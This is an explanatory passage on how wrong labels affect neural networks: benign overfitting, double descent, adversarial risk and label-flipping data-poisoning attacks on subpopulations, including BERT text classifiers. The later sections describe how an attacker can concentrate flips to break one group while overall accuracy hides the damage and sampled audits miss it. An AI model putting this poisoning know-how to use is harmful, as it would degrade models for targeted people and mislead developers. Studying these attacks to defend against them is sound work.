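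Ordinary networks seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues flipped various fractions of the labels on CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, then trained a wide ResNet until it fit every training label. Test error rose with the fraction flipped and leveled off above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually added about one point of test error, as it would for a nearest-neighbor classifier. Even when every input had the same true class, a small network that fit slightly noisy labels perfectly still misclassified some inputs. With early stopping, the results were close to benign.

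The team estimated these limits from datasets of moderate size and left open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on some other task. But *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also found little sign of thin spikes. The largest networks in its experiments confidently predicted the wrong label throughout a small neighborhood of each mislabeled example.

### When theory proves that overfitting is benign

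Most proofs of benign overfitting require inputs with many dimensions compared with the number of examples. We can see why in a linear model whose inputs each consist of 10,000 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's inner product with itself is about 10,000, but its inner product with another input is typically about 100 in size. A weight change that moves the output by 1 on a mislabeled input therefore moves it by about 0.01 on a new one. The effects of 100 such changes partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. With 10,000 wrong labels, they would add up to about 1, as large as the change on each mislabeled input.

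For inputs of fixed dimension, Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs and describes certain very wide networks. A kernel's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how readily it fits progressively finer patterns. Let σ² be the variance of the errors in the labels, which is also the lowest possible squared error on noisy test labels. If the model fits every label, its test error in the limit depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall:

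- If λᵢ is proportional to 1/(i logᵃ i) with a > 1, the test error approaches σ², which is benign.
- If λᵢ is proportional to i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, it approaches aσ², which is tempered.
- If λᵢ falls at least as fast as i to the power −log i, it grows without limit, which is catastrophic.

For wide ReLU networks in this limit, a is (d + 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the data. The excess error is therefore σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance when d = 10. The calculation uses approximations from statistical physics, but its results matched simulations. A fixed penalty on large weights also makes the outcome benign, though the model no longer fits every label.

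Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mind the spikes* that such networks don't overfit benignly in regression with fixed dimension. As with the points on a line, roughly n fitted errors each disturb a region with a volume of about 1/n, so the total damage doesn't vanish. To avoid this, the fitted function must be much spikier, which the team achieved by adding tiny, rapid oscillations to the activation function. Networks with this change predicted well on small, low-dimensional datasets even after fitting the noise.

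Memorized wrong labels do less harm in classification than in regression, because only the predicted class counts. If the true class is +1 and a memorized wrong label nearby lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, the output is still positive, so the prediction is correct.

### Why test error peaks when a network can barely fit its data

Label noise can do the most damage when a network is just large enough to fit it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained 18-layer ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels flipped in *Deep Double Descent*. As the width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error approached zero, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

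Without added label noise, the CIFAR-10 curve only plateaued at that point, but the CIFAR-100 curve still peaked. The team's blog post, also titled *Deep Double Descent* (2019), describes the peak without label noise as "much smaller and easy to miss". *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that the peak gets higher as the share of wrong labels increases.

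Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the peak, the network has effectively only one way to fit the data, and that fit is very sensitive to errors. A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the correct label for both is 1. If someone records the second label as 1.1, the only weights that fit both labels are −9 and 10. The model then outputs −9 for the new input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1.

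If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, many sets of weights fit both labels, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest norm. The same error in the label now changes the third weight by about 0.1 and hardly affects the other two. A larger network may likewise be able to memorize a wrong label without disturbing the rest of what it has learned.

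*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) describes the peak in terms of variance, the part of the error that comes from predictions changing with the training sample. As networks get wider, variance first rises and then falls. Label noise increases variance, and with enough noise the rise in variance outweighs the gains from width.

The peak can also appear when the amount of data or the training time changes. More examples are harder to fit, so the peak moves to larger networks. As a result, translation models of some sizes did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Large networks trained on noisy labels can pass through the peak during training, so that test error falls, rises and falls again. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the early minimum, so stopping early would have given a worse network.

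Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that test loss rises again in very wide networks when there is enough label noise relative to the amount of data. They saw this with as little as 20% noise. In their simplified model, the part of the loss due to noise grows from zero toward a ceiling as the network gets wider, and the ceiling is lower when there is more data. Weight penalties and training methods designed for noisy labels made the final rise more pronounced, because they helped medium-sized networks most.

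### Harm that test accuracy misses

A classifier can have high test accuracy and still be easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The adversarial risk at distance ρ is

P(the classifier gives some input within distance ρ of x a class other than x's true class),

where x is a random new input. Test error counts only mistakes on x itself.

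Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that fitting wrong labels can raise adversarial error while test error stays low. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network. With little pixel noise, the copies were too similar for the network to memorize the wrong labels, and both kinds of error stayed low. With a pixel-noise variance of 1, the network fitted every label. Test error then stayed close to zero over a range of label-flipping rates, while adversarial error rose considerably. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster than test error.

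The team then looked at where the adversarial examples lay in the network's internal features. Altered pictures of a 0 that the network classified as 1 were mostly close to training pictures of a 0 labeled "1". There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 training steps, when the network had learned only the correct labels, than after 160 steps, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. This supports the explanation that an attacker can fool the network by moving an input toward a training example whose wrong label the network has memorized.

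Adversarial training (training on altered images) avoids some of this memorization. When the team randomized 15% of MNIST's labels, ordinary training fitted them all. An adversarially trained network missed 997 training labels, 994 of them randomized. But roughly 8,100 of the 9,000 or so randomized labels were wrong, so the network still fitted at least 7,100 wrong labels.

Adversarial training also makes networks miss unusual examples with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ordinary test accuracy from 95.25% to 92.77% when the training used small alterations and to 81.62% when it used larger ones. Wrong labels aren't the only cause of adversarial examples, and Sanyal and colleagues found that removing the wrong labels wasn't enough to make a network robust. Still, they warn that someone could insert label noise into a dataset to make models vulnerable without lowering their test accuracy.

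### Why most inputs end up close to a fitted error

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that with enough data, any classifier that fits random label errors is vulnerable to adversarial attack, whatever its type or training method. Their theorem assumes two classes and m training inputs drawn independently from the same source as new ones. It also assumes that each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the input, and that the classifier reproduces every training label.

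Choose any bounded, closed region C of the input space, and let μ(C) be the share of inputs that fall in it. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover C. If

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) × ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4 at distance ρ.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take the more common true class in C, which accounts for at least half of the inputs there.
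2. Discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class. There are at most N such balls, so the remaining ones hold at least half of the class, or a quarter of all inputs in C.
3. A training example of this class has a chance of at least η/(2N) of being in a given remaining ball with a wrong label. With high probability, at least μ(C)m/4 training examples belong to the class. The chance that the ball contains no wrong label is then at most (1 − η/(2N)) to the power μ(C)m/4, which is at most δ/(2N) for the required m. Even over all the balls, the chance of missing any is at most δ/2.
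4. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. Every input of this class in a remaining ball is therefore within ρ of a mislabeled example, and the classifier gives that example the wrong class.

Suppose 100 balls cover all the inputs, 10% of the labels are wrong and δ is 5%. The theorem then requires about 66,400 examples, of which about 6,600 have wrong labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, it requires ten times as many examples but the same number of wrong labels. The guarantee depends on the number of wrong labels the network fits, so a larger dataset with the same error rate is more vulnerable.

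The required number of examples, N, grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so it is far too large to be useful for images. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for pixel changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet experiments had shown the effect with 50,000. They also proved that a bound that holds for every classifier and every dataset cannot be much better. On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy examples and still have an adversarial risk close to zero.

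How vulnerable real networks are must therefore depend on the functions they learn. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the region a network gets wrong around a memorized wrong label may be narrow among realistic inputs but much wider just outside them, so a small unnatural change can push many inputs into it. Small experiments with three-dimensional data fit this idea, but they don't establish it for images.

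Wrong labels on rare kinds of input can increase adversarial risk less, because few other inputs are nearby. Paleka and Sanyal found that ResNets trained to fit human labeling errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had lower adversarial risk than ResNets trained with uniform noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, where about 9% of the human labels were wrong, the network was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. The mislabeled images also had higher memorization scores than average, which suggests that people mislabeled unusual images more often.

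### Random errors compared with chosen ones

Paleka and Sanyal also compared random errors with the worst possible poisoning. Their poisoner adds ηm mislabeled examples at any inputs it likes, and the rest of the m training examples have correct labels. This is more power than a label flipper has, who can't choose new inputs. In the random case, there are T examples, and each label is wrong with probability η. The theorem states that

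random adversarial risk at distance 2ρ ≥ ½ × poisoned adversarial risk at distance ρ,

provided that the poisoned risk doesn't shrink toward zero and T is at least on the order of m log m. The formal version counts only the risk from being close to a wrong label, and leaves out the risk near the ordinary boundary between classes.

Uniform noise is therefore nearly as harmful as worst-case poisoning on this measure, up to a factor of two in risk, a factor of two in distance and a logarithmic factor in data. The extra data means more wrong labels at the same error rate. With m = 50,000 and η = 1%, the poisoner adds 500 wrong labels. If those labels make half of all inputs vulnerable, the formal theorem needs about 1.84 million examples, about 18,400 of them mislabeled, to guarantee comparable harm from uniform noise with 95% confidence. Fewer examples may be enough.

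How much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip depends on which harm one counts. Suppose 50,000 examples form 100 equal clusters, each so tight that fitting one wrong label makes every input in it vulnerable. An attacker needs 100 flips, one per cluster, to make all the inputs vulnerable, while 251 random flips would reach about 92 of the clusters. The random flips would average only 2.5 per cluster of 500, so no cluster would come close to having a wrong majority. Putting all 251 flips in one cluster would give it a wrong majority but leave the other 99 without errors.

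## Does it matter where the wrong labels lie?

The same number of wrong labels can barely affect a network's accuracy or lower it substantially, depending on where they lie. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN Depends on its Concentration* (2018), Drory, Avidan and colleagues corrupted 20% of the MNIST training labels in two ways. When they picked the images at random, a convolutional network still classified close to 100% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to about 80% when they instead relabeled whole groups of similar images.

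One explanation is that a network tends to predict the plurality label, the most common training label among the examples nearest to an input. A wrong label changes the prediction only if it helps a wrong class become the most common one nearby. Random errors rarely do this, but relabeling a group of examples does it throughout the group.

### The most common label nearby

The main evidence comes from Drory and colleagues, who trained networks on several kinds of label noise and examined their softmax outputs on test images. With C classes and a fraction p of the training labels corrupted, the true class typically got a probability of about 1 − p + p/C, and each other class about p/C. On CIFAR-10 with 30% uniform noise, these are 73% and 3%, the same mix as in the training labels around a typical image. When every wrong label for a class was the same other class, a second peak appeared at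 that other class, with a height roughly proportional to the noise level.

Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning that its average is lowest only when the model outputs the true probabilities of the labels it is trained on. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, note that label noise will "inevitably" pull a flexible model trained with any such loss toward the distribution of the noisy labels.

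The loss alone doesn't determine which examples count as similar. Drory's team measured similarity by a network's features, the 256 numbers that its next-to-last layer computes for each image. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the softmax output for a test image was usually close to the labels of its nearest training images. However, they chose the best-fitting number of neighbors for each image, from 10 to 300, which makes a close match easier to get.

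### A formula for nearest neighbors

A network is too complicated for an exact formula, so Drory and colleagues derived one for the k-nearest-neighbor classifier. This method finds the k training examples closest to a new input and predicts their most common label. The chance that a neighbor has label j is

q_j = (1 − p)c_j + p(P(j|1)c₁ + … + P(j|C)c_C),

where c_i is the share of neighbors whose true class is i, and P(j|i) is the chance that a corrupted label of class i becomes j. If n₁ to n_C are the numbers of neighbors with each label, and t is the true class, then

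chance of a correct prediction = the sum of k!/(n₁! … n_C!) × q₁^n₁ × … × q_C^n_C

over all combinations of counts that add up to k and in which n_t is larger than every other count. The formula treats the neighbors as independent draws and counts ties as errors.

Suppose there are ten classes and all 25 neighbors of an input truly belong to its class. With 80% uniform noise, an average of 7 neighbors have the right label and each wrong label appears on 2, so the prediction is usually right. If 60% of the labels instead change to one wrong class, an average of 10 neighbors have the right label and 15 have the wrong one, so the prediction is usually wrong.

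The number of neighbors matters most when the right label has only a small lead. If 40% of the labels change to one wrong class, the formula gives an accuracy of 60% with one neighbor (the share of labels that are still right), 68% with 5 and 85% with 25.

The formula closely matched the measured accuracy of nearest-neighbor classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The MNIST classifiers compared images pixel by pixel, and the others compared features from trained networks.

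They then compared the formula with convolutional networks on the same three datasets. In most cases, a network's accuracy followed the curves for its kind of noise and clearly differed from the curves for other kinds. When each class had one possible wrong label, accuracy held up until nearly half the labels had changed. With uniform noise on ten classes, it didn't drop noticeably until near 90%.

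The formula fits networks less closely than it fits nearest neighbors. A network has no fixed k, so the team drew curves for several values of k and checked whether the network's results resembled them. They describe the formula as a first-order approximation. They also stopped training early, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks that have memorized their wrong labels. Mallinar and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks trained until they fit every label behave more like the formula with k = 1.

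### Relabeling whole groups

To make locally concentrated noise, Drory and colleagues trained a network on clean labels and used its features to divide each class into clusters of similar images. They then picked one cluster in each class and gave every image in it the same wrong label. This made about 10% of all labels wrong with ten clusters per class, and about 50% with two.

If the clusters are compact, a new image's neighbors nearly all come from a relabeled cluster, which makes the prediction wrong, or nearly all come from outside one, which makes it right. If new images are spread in the same way as the training images, accuracy should be about 1 − p, or 80% at 20% noise. The network therefore has no tolerance for such errors, although the same number of random ones would hardly affect it.

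The team gives the example of a labeler who marks every poodle as a cat. A network trained on these labels has no examples that contradict the labeler, so "poodles are cats" looks like any other pattern in the data.

In *A Spectral Perspective of DNN Robustness to Label Noise*, Bar, Drory and Giryes offer another explanation for the tolerance of random errors. Ordinary training favors smooth functions, so it weakens high frequencies, which are rapid changes in the output between nearby inputs. Random label noise consists mainly of such changes. The explanation also suggests why concentrated errors survive training, since relabeling a whole cluster creates a rapid change only at the cluster's edge.

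### An illustration with 3,000 flips

A simple model shows how much the placement of flips can matter. Suppose 10,000 training examples from two classes form 400 groups of 25, and every example in a group has the same true class. The classifier gives each new input the majority label of its group, and new inputs are equally likely to fall in any group. Someone flips 3,000 of the labels, or 30%.

To overturn a group, at least 13 of its 25 labels must be wrong. If the flips are random, a group has 7.5 wrong labels on average, and the chance of n wrong labels is very close to

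25!/(n!(25 − n)!) × 0.3ⁿ × 0.7²⁵⁻ⁿ.

This gives 1.148% for 13 wrong labels, 0.422% for 14 and 0.178% for 15 or more. The total is about 1.7%, or 7 of the 400 groups. The nearest-neighbor formula gives the same error rate for k = 25 and p = 30% when all wrong labels are the same class.

Flipping a whole group takes 25 flips, so 3,000 flips overturn 120 groups. But 13 flips are enough to overturn a group, so the same 3,000 flips can overturn 230 groups, with ten left over.

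| Placement of the 3,000 flips | Groups overturned | Accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 7 (1.7%) | 98.3% |
| All 25 labels in each of 120 groups | 120 (30%) | 70% |
| 13 labels in each of 230 groups | 230 (57.5%) | 42.5% |

Group size has a large effect on random flips but a much smaller one on chosen flips. The next table varies the group size, still with 10,000 examples and 3,000 flips.

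| Group size | Overturned by random flips | Overturned by flipping whole groups | Overturned by flipping bare majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 30% | 50% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 30% | 57.5% |
| 125 | Less than 0.001% | 30% | 58.8% |

Random flips are less likely to produce a wrong majority in larger groups, so they do less harm. An attacker still needs to flip only slightly more than half the labels in a group to overturn its majority. An attacker who flips a fraction f of all labels, where f is below one half, can therefore overturn the majority in nearly a fraction 2f of the groups, however large the dataset is.

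Unlike the data in this model, real data doesn't come in separate groups of equal size, and a network's prediction for one kind of input also depends on examples of other kinds. If a small group lies among many correctly labeled examples of the same class, the network might classify it correctly despite 13 wrong labels. In a larger group, a few flipped labels placed close together could cause errors even if most of the group's labels are correct. The attacker in the model also knows exactly where the groups are.

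The majority rule also leaves out memorization. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example would get about 30% of new inputs wrong under all three placements. Placement therefore matters in the model because the classifier averages over many labels, as networks tend to do early in training. Averaging protects against scattered errors, but it lets an attacker who can create wrong majorities do more damage than they could to a classifier that copies single labels.

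### The shape of the noise

Errors can also depend on the input without filling whole clusters. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022) compared errors near the boundaries between classes with errors far from them. They began with artificial two-dimensional data in which each class had a Gaussian distribution. Some classes overlapped and others were easy to separate. The training set had 100 examples per class, and the network had two hidden layers of ten units each.

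For each example, they compared the probability of its true class with that of the most likely wrong class:

ratio = P(true class | input) / P(most likely wrong class | input).

The ratio is close to 1 for examples near a boundary and large for those deep inside a class. One kind of noise was most likely to mislabel examples with a low ratio, while another, which the team calls GapMax, was most likely to mislabel those with a high ratio. Both changed the label to the most likely wrong class.

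GapMax did the most damage. It lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, while uniform noise and noise that depended only on the class did little harm at those levels. With data in five dimensions, GapMax was again the most harmful at low noise levels. However, the difference between noise that depended on the input and noise that depended only on the class seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

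Errors near a boundary do less harm partly because the correct answer there is uncertain. Suppose 100 examples with nearly the same features include 95 from class A and 5 from class B. If we swap every label, a classifier that predicts the most common label will choose B, and its accuracy on such inputs will fall from 95% to 5%. With 55 examples from A and 45 from B, the same 100 swaps lower accuracy only from 55% to 45%.

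An attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels has less reason to avoid boundaries. In the first group, changing 46 labels from A to B is enough to make B more common, which lowers accuracy there by 90 points. In the second, changing 6 labels is enough and lowers accuracy by 10 points. Both work out to roughly two points per flip. GapMax is therefore a harmful kind of noise, but not necessarily the best use of a limited number of flips.

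### Results on images

Oyen and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer ResNet. They measured image similarity with an image hash, a short code that is nearly the same for pictures that look alike. For class-dependent noise, they changed labels to those of the classes with the nearest average hashes. For input-dependent noise, they applied GapMax, using each image's distances from the class averages in place of the probabilities. They also varied the spread, the number of wrong classes that one class's labels could change to.

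The table shows test accuracy without any method for handling noisy labels. The first figure in each pair is for class-dependent noise and the second is for input-dependent noise.

| Dataset | Spread | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 78.2% / 76.9% | 58.9% / 59.9% | 35.3% / 35.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 80.8% / 78.7% | 66.9% / 63.7% | 48.7% / 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 57.4% / 53.8% | 42.2% / 37.2% | 24.3% / 20.4% |
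| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 57.5% / 54.6% | 47.8% / 39.3% | 34.2% / 22.7% |

Input-dependent noise was usually more harmful, but the differences at 20% noise were only one to four points. On CIFAR-10 with a spread of 1, it was slightly less harmful at the higher noise levels. These results support the claim much less strongly than the artificial data does.

Memorization may explain part of this. If wrong labels are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the right label remains the most common one until the fraction of flipped labels reaches s/(s + 1), which is 83% when s is 5. The theory by Oyen's team predicts high accuracy up to that point, but for the best possible classifier rather than a trained network. The ResNet lost accuracy steadily from the start, as a network that memorizes wrong labels would. If it did memorize them, it had already lost much of the averaging that makes scattered errors less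 harmful than concentrated ones.

CleanLab's results fit this explanation at high noise levels. Before training, the method removes examples it classifies as mislabeled. With 60% noise and a spread of 2 on CIFAR-10, it reached 73.1% accuracy with class-dependent noise but only 56.9% with input-dependent noise. Without it, the two figures were almost equal, at 40.6% and 39.5%. At 20% noise, however, CleanLab did about equally well on both kinds.

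The measure of similarity also matters. In a second version of the test, Oyen and colleagues replaced the image hash with features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise and a spread of 2, the gap between the two kinds of noise after CleanLab was 13 points with these features and 5 points with the hash. This may be because a network's features better predict which images another network will treat as similar. But the gap didn't consistently widen on CIFAR-10, so the evidence is mixed.

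### What a noise rate leaves out

A noise rate measures how many labels are wrong, but not where they lie. A class-by-class error table also shows which classes people confuse or attackers swap, but not where the wrong labels lie within each class.

In the illustration, suppose each class has 200 groups and the person flips 1,500 labels in each class. All three placements allow this, because the random flips, the 120 whole groups, and the 230 groups with 13 flips (plus the ten leftover flips) can each be split evenly between the classes. In each case, the table shows that 70% of the labels in each class are right and 30% name the other class. Yet the three classifiers have accuracies of about 98%, 70% and 42%.

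Drory's experiments show the same problem with real images. Changing randomly chosen labels in each class to one other class did little harm until the noise approached 50%. Relabeling clusters to one other class lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the noise, although both kinds of noise can produce the same error table.

Zhu and colleagues identify a more useful quantity: the share of inputs, ε, for which the most common label isn't the most likely true class. They prove that no learning method using only the noisy labels can guarantee an average excess error below

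(1 − 1/C)ε,

where C is the number of classes. The best general strategy for these inputs is to guess, which is right one time in C. With ten classes and ε = 20%, the limit is 18 points, close to the 20 points that Drory's network lost when 20% of the labels were wrong in clusters. More data or a better loss function can't remove this error without further assumptions about the labels.

A limit on the error rates doesn't solve the problem either. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies input-dependent noise in two-class problems where the two error rates always add up to less than 1. An input that is certainly positive could still have a 60% chance of a negative label, making the wrong label more likely than the right one, as long as the chance of the opposite error for that input was below 40%.

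They prove that the unavoidable error in such problems is proportional to the average noise rate, even with unlimited examples. This remains true even if most inputs clearly belong to one class and the class of some inputs is certain, two assumptions that researchers often use to handle class-dependent noise. To do better, a developer needs some clean labels or stronger assumptions about the data.

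### The price of one cluster

The number of flips needed to change one kind of prediction depends on how many training examples support it. If n examples form K equal clusters, each cluster has n/K examples, and slightly more than half of them must have a wrong label to overturn it. That takes about n/(2K) flips, or

flips needed / all labels ≈ 1/(2K).

This is 5% of the data with 10 clusters, 0.5% with 100 and 0.125% with 400. In the illustration, rounding makes it 13 of 10,000 labels, or 0.13%. With two classes, the early-stopping theorem for clustered data tolerates even fewer wrong labels. It stops applying when the wrong labels in one cluster exceed about 1/(4K) of all labels.

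Making the network misclassify one of K clusters affects only about 1/K of new inputs, so it barely changes overall accuracy. But it matters to an attacker who wants errors on one subpopulation.

Random errors reduce the number of labels such an attack has to flip. If 7 of the 25 labels in a group are already wrong, the classifier still predicts the right class, but an attacker needs to flip only 6 more labels, instead of 13, to change the prediction. A network that tolerates many random errors can therefore have little protection left against deliberate ones.

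Checking a random sample of labels is also a poor way to find a broken cluster. If 13 of 10,000 labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 77% chance of containing none of them. Such a sample can show that the overall noise rate is low, but not that the right label is the most common one for every kind of input.

Comparing each label with those of its neighbors has a different weakness, because it can fail where wrong labels are concentrated. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, use the nearest neighbors in a network's features to decide which labels to keep. Their guarantee for a limited number of examples depends partly on how spread out the wrong labels are. In a group with 13 wrong labels and 12 right ones, a filter that keeps only the majority label would keep all the wrong labels and discard all the right ones.

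## What can an attacker who chooses the flips achieve?

An attacker who chooses which labels are wrong can make a network misclassify most inputs of one kind while its overall accuracy hardly changes. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) showed this with images, text and census data in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. They define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance. The attack also works on members of the subpopulation that the attacker has never seen.

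### Attacks on one group

The attacker in these experiments can't see the victim's training data or trained weights, but has other data from the same source and usually knows the design of the victim's network. For CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues gave the victim 25,000 of the training images and the attacker the other 25,000. The attacker trained a network on its images, used the network's features to sort them into 100 clusters, and added images from one cluster to the victim's training set, all with the same wrong label.

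A poisoning rate of 1 means the attacker adds as many examples as the group already has. The team separately measured how much the error rate rose on test images from the group and on all other test images.

On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images raised the error on one group by 74 percentage points. The attack targeted VGG-16, which had been pretrained on ImageNet and then had all its weights fine-tuned. The table shows the average rise in error, in percentage points, for the five most affected groups. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the network classifies by gender. IMDB contains film reviews, which the language model BERT classifies as positive or negative.

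| Data | What the team trained | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional network | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | All of VGG-16 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| UTKFace | Last layer of VGG-16 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |
| UTKFace | All of VGG-16 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | Last parts of BERT | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| IMDB | All of BERT | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |

Errors outside the attacked group rose much less. At a rate of 1, with all weights trained, the average rise was 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on UTKFace and 0.5 on IMDB.

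The figures for single groups are imprecise because UTKFace's test set had only about 60 faces per cluster, and selecting the worst groups after seeing the results biases their figures upward. The attack did much more damage when the attacker knew the victim's network. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with features from a different network, the average damage to the ten worst groups at a rate of 1 fell from 52 points to 16.

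In all the results in the table, the attacker added examples with unaltered inputs and wrong labels. An attacker who can only flip labels can't add examples, but needs fewer changes to reach the same mix of labels. In a group of 100, adding 100 wrongly labeled examples makes half the labels wrong, and so does relabeling 50 of the originals. To reach two wrong labels for every correct one, the attacker would need 200 additions or 67 flips.

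In a separate test on UTKFace, the attacker could also adjust the pixels of the added faces. When only the last layer was trained, this raised the average damage to ten groups from 8 points to 39. When all the weights were trained, that method was too slow to run, and a faster one did less damage than wrong labels alone (18 points compared with 24).

The results follow the majority rule only loosely. At a rate of 0.5, about a third of the group's labels are wrong, so the network should still predict the right label. But the worst CIFAR-10 groups lost 29 points of accuracy on average, perhaps because the network memorized some of the wrong labels and applied them to similar images. At a rate of 2, wrong labels outnumber right ones two to one, so accuracy should fall to zero, but it didn't for any group.

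### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Suppose the attacked group makes up a share β of all inputs. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − β) × accuracy outside the group + β × accuracy inside it.

If the attack changes only the predictions inside a group that makes up a fraction β of inputs, overall accuracy falls by β times the drop inside the group, so by at most β. For example, if a network with 86% accuracy starts to misclassify every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of inputs, its overall accuracy is still at least 85.5%. A drop this small is hard to notice, because chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.35 points on a test set of 10,000 images, and the developer has no unpoisoned copy of the model to compare it with.

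Real attacks also lower accuracy somewhat outside the attacked group, which can make the cause harder to find. With β at 1%, a loss of 61.6 points inside the group and 1.3 points outside it lowers overall accuracy by about 1.9 points. Two-thirds of that overall loss comes from inputs outside the group.

Testing the model on the group alone would easily reveal the attack. If accuracy in the group falls from 86% to 25%, the model will typically classify 5 of 20 sampled images correctly instead of 17. But the developer would have to know which group to check and have correctly labeled examples from it.

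The harm can matter even when β is small. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that used census data to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. One of the groups they targeted was Black women whose education ended with high school, and the model's accuracy for them fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The bound also limits the attacker, who must cause errors on at least 10% of inputs to lower overall accuracy by 10 points. Errors that widespread are much harder to hide.

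### Are larger models more exposed?

In the table above, the attacks did more damage when the team trained more weights. On UTKFace and IMDB, however, the network was the same size in both rows, and only the trained part differed. Training only a linear layer on fixed features also protected networks against random errors, and the same effect may explain these two comparisons.

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the model. They flipped the labels of existing examples in 1,626 experiments on three datasets: the same kind of census data, internet comments classified as toxic or not (CivilComments), and photographs of celebrities classified by gender (CelebA). They defined the groups by attributes in the data, such as a person's education or the religion a comment mentions.

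Flipping half of a group's labels damaged the largest models 82% more than the smallest on the census data and 27% more on the comments, with no difference on the photographs. Flipping two-thirds raised these gaps to 89%, 45% and 22%, respectively.

These averages hide large differences between groups. In the largest groups, with two-thirds of the labels flipped, model size made a difference of only one or two points. The smallest groups were hard to poison whichever model was used. Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points for BERT Tiny and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium.

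An experiment with artificial two-dimensional data suggests why. When Gupta and colleagues poisoned one group, the boundary of a logistic regression model hardly moved, because correctly labeled examples from neighboring groups held it in place, while a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group. A more flexible model can learn a separate answer for each group, so neighboring groups give the poisoned one less protection.

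The evidence for a general rule is moderate. With two-thirds of the labels flipped, the largest comment model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups. If each group were a coin toss, the largest model would do worse on at least 21 of the 32 about 6% of the time. Also, none of the models is large by current standards.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how many training points an attacker had to add to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. They compared thousands of groups in artificial and census data. The attacker could design the inputs as well as the labels, so the numbers don't carry over to label flipping, but the differences between groups are still informative.

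Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied widely when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, the attacker had to add points equal to about 5% of the training set for one group and nearly 36% for another. One group took twice as many added points as another of similar size, even though both lay at about the same distance from the boundary and the clean classifier classified every member of both correctly.

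The best predictor of how easily a group can be attacked was the difference in loss on the clean data between two classifiers. The first fits the clean data best, and the second gets at least half of the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. The group is easy to attack when this difference is small, meaning the classifier can change its answer for the group without making many mistakes elsewhere. This fits the finding about model size, because a flexible model can do that for more groups.

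A group's size, and its accuracy and loss before the attack, were poor predictors on their own. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that small groups are hard to poison, but the two teams measured different things. Rose and colleagues counted how many points each group required. Gupta and colleagues always flipped the same share of a group's labels, so larger groups received more flips. At two-thirds, a group of 314 comments received 209 flips and a group of 5,541 received 3,694.

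### Lowering accuracy on all inputs

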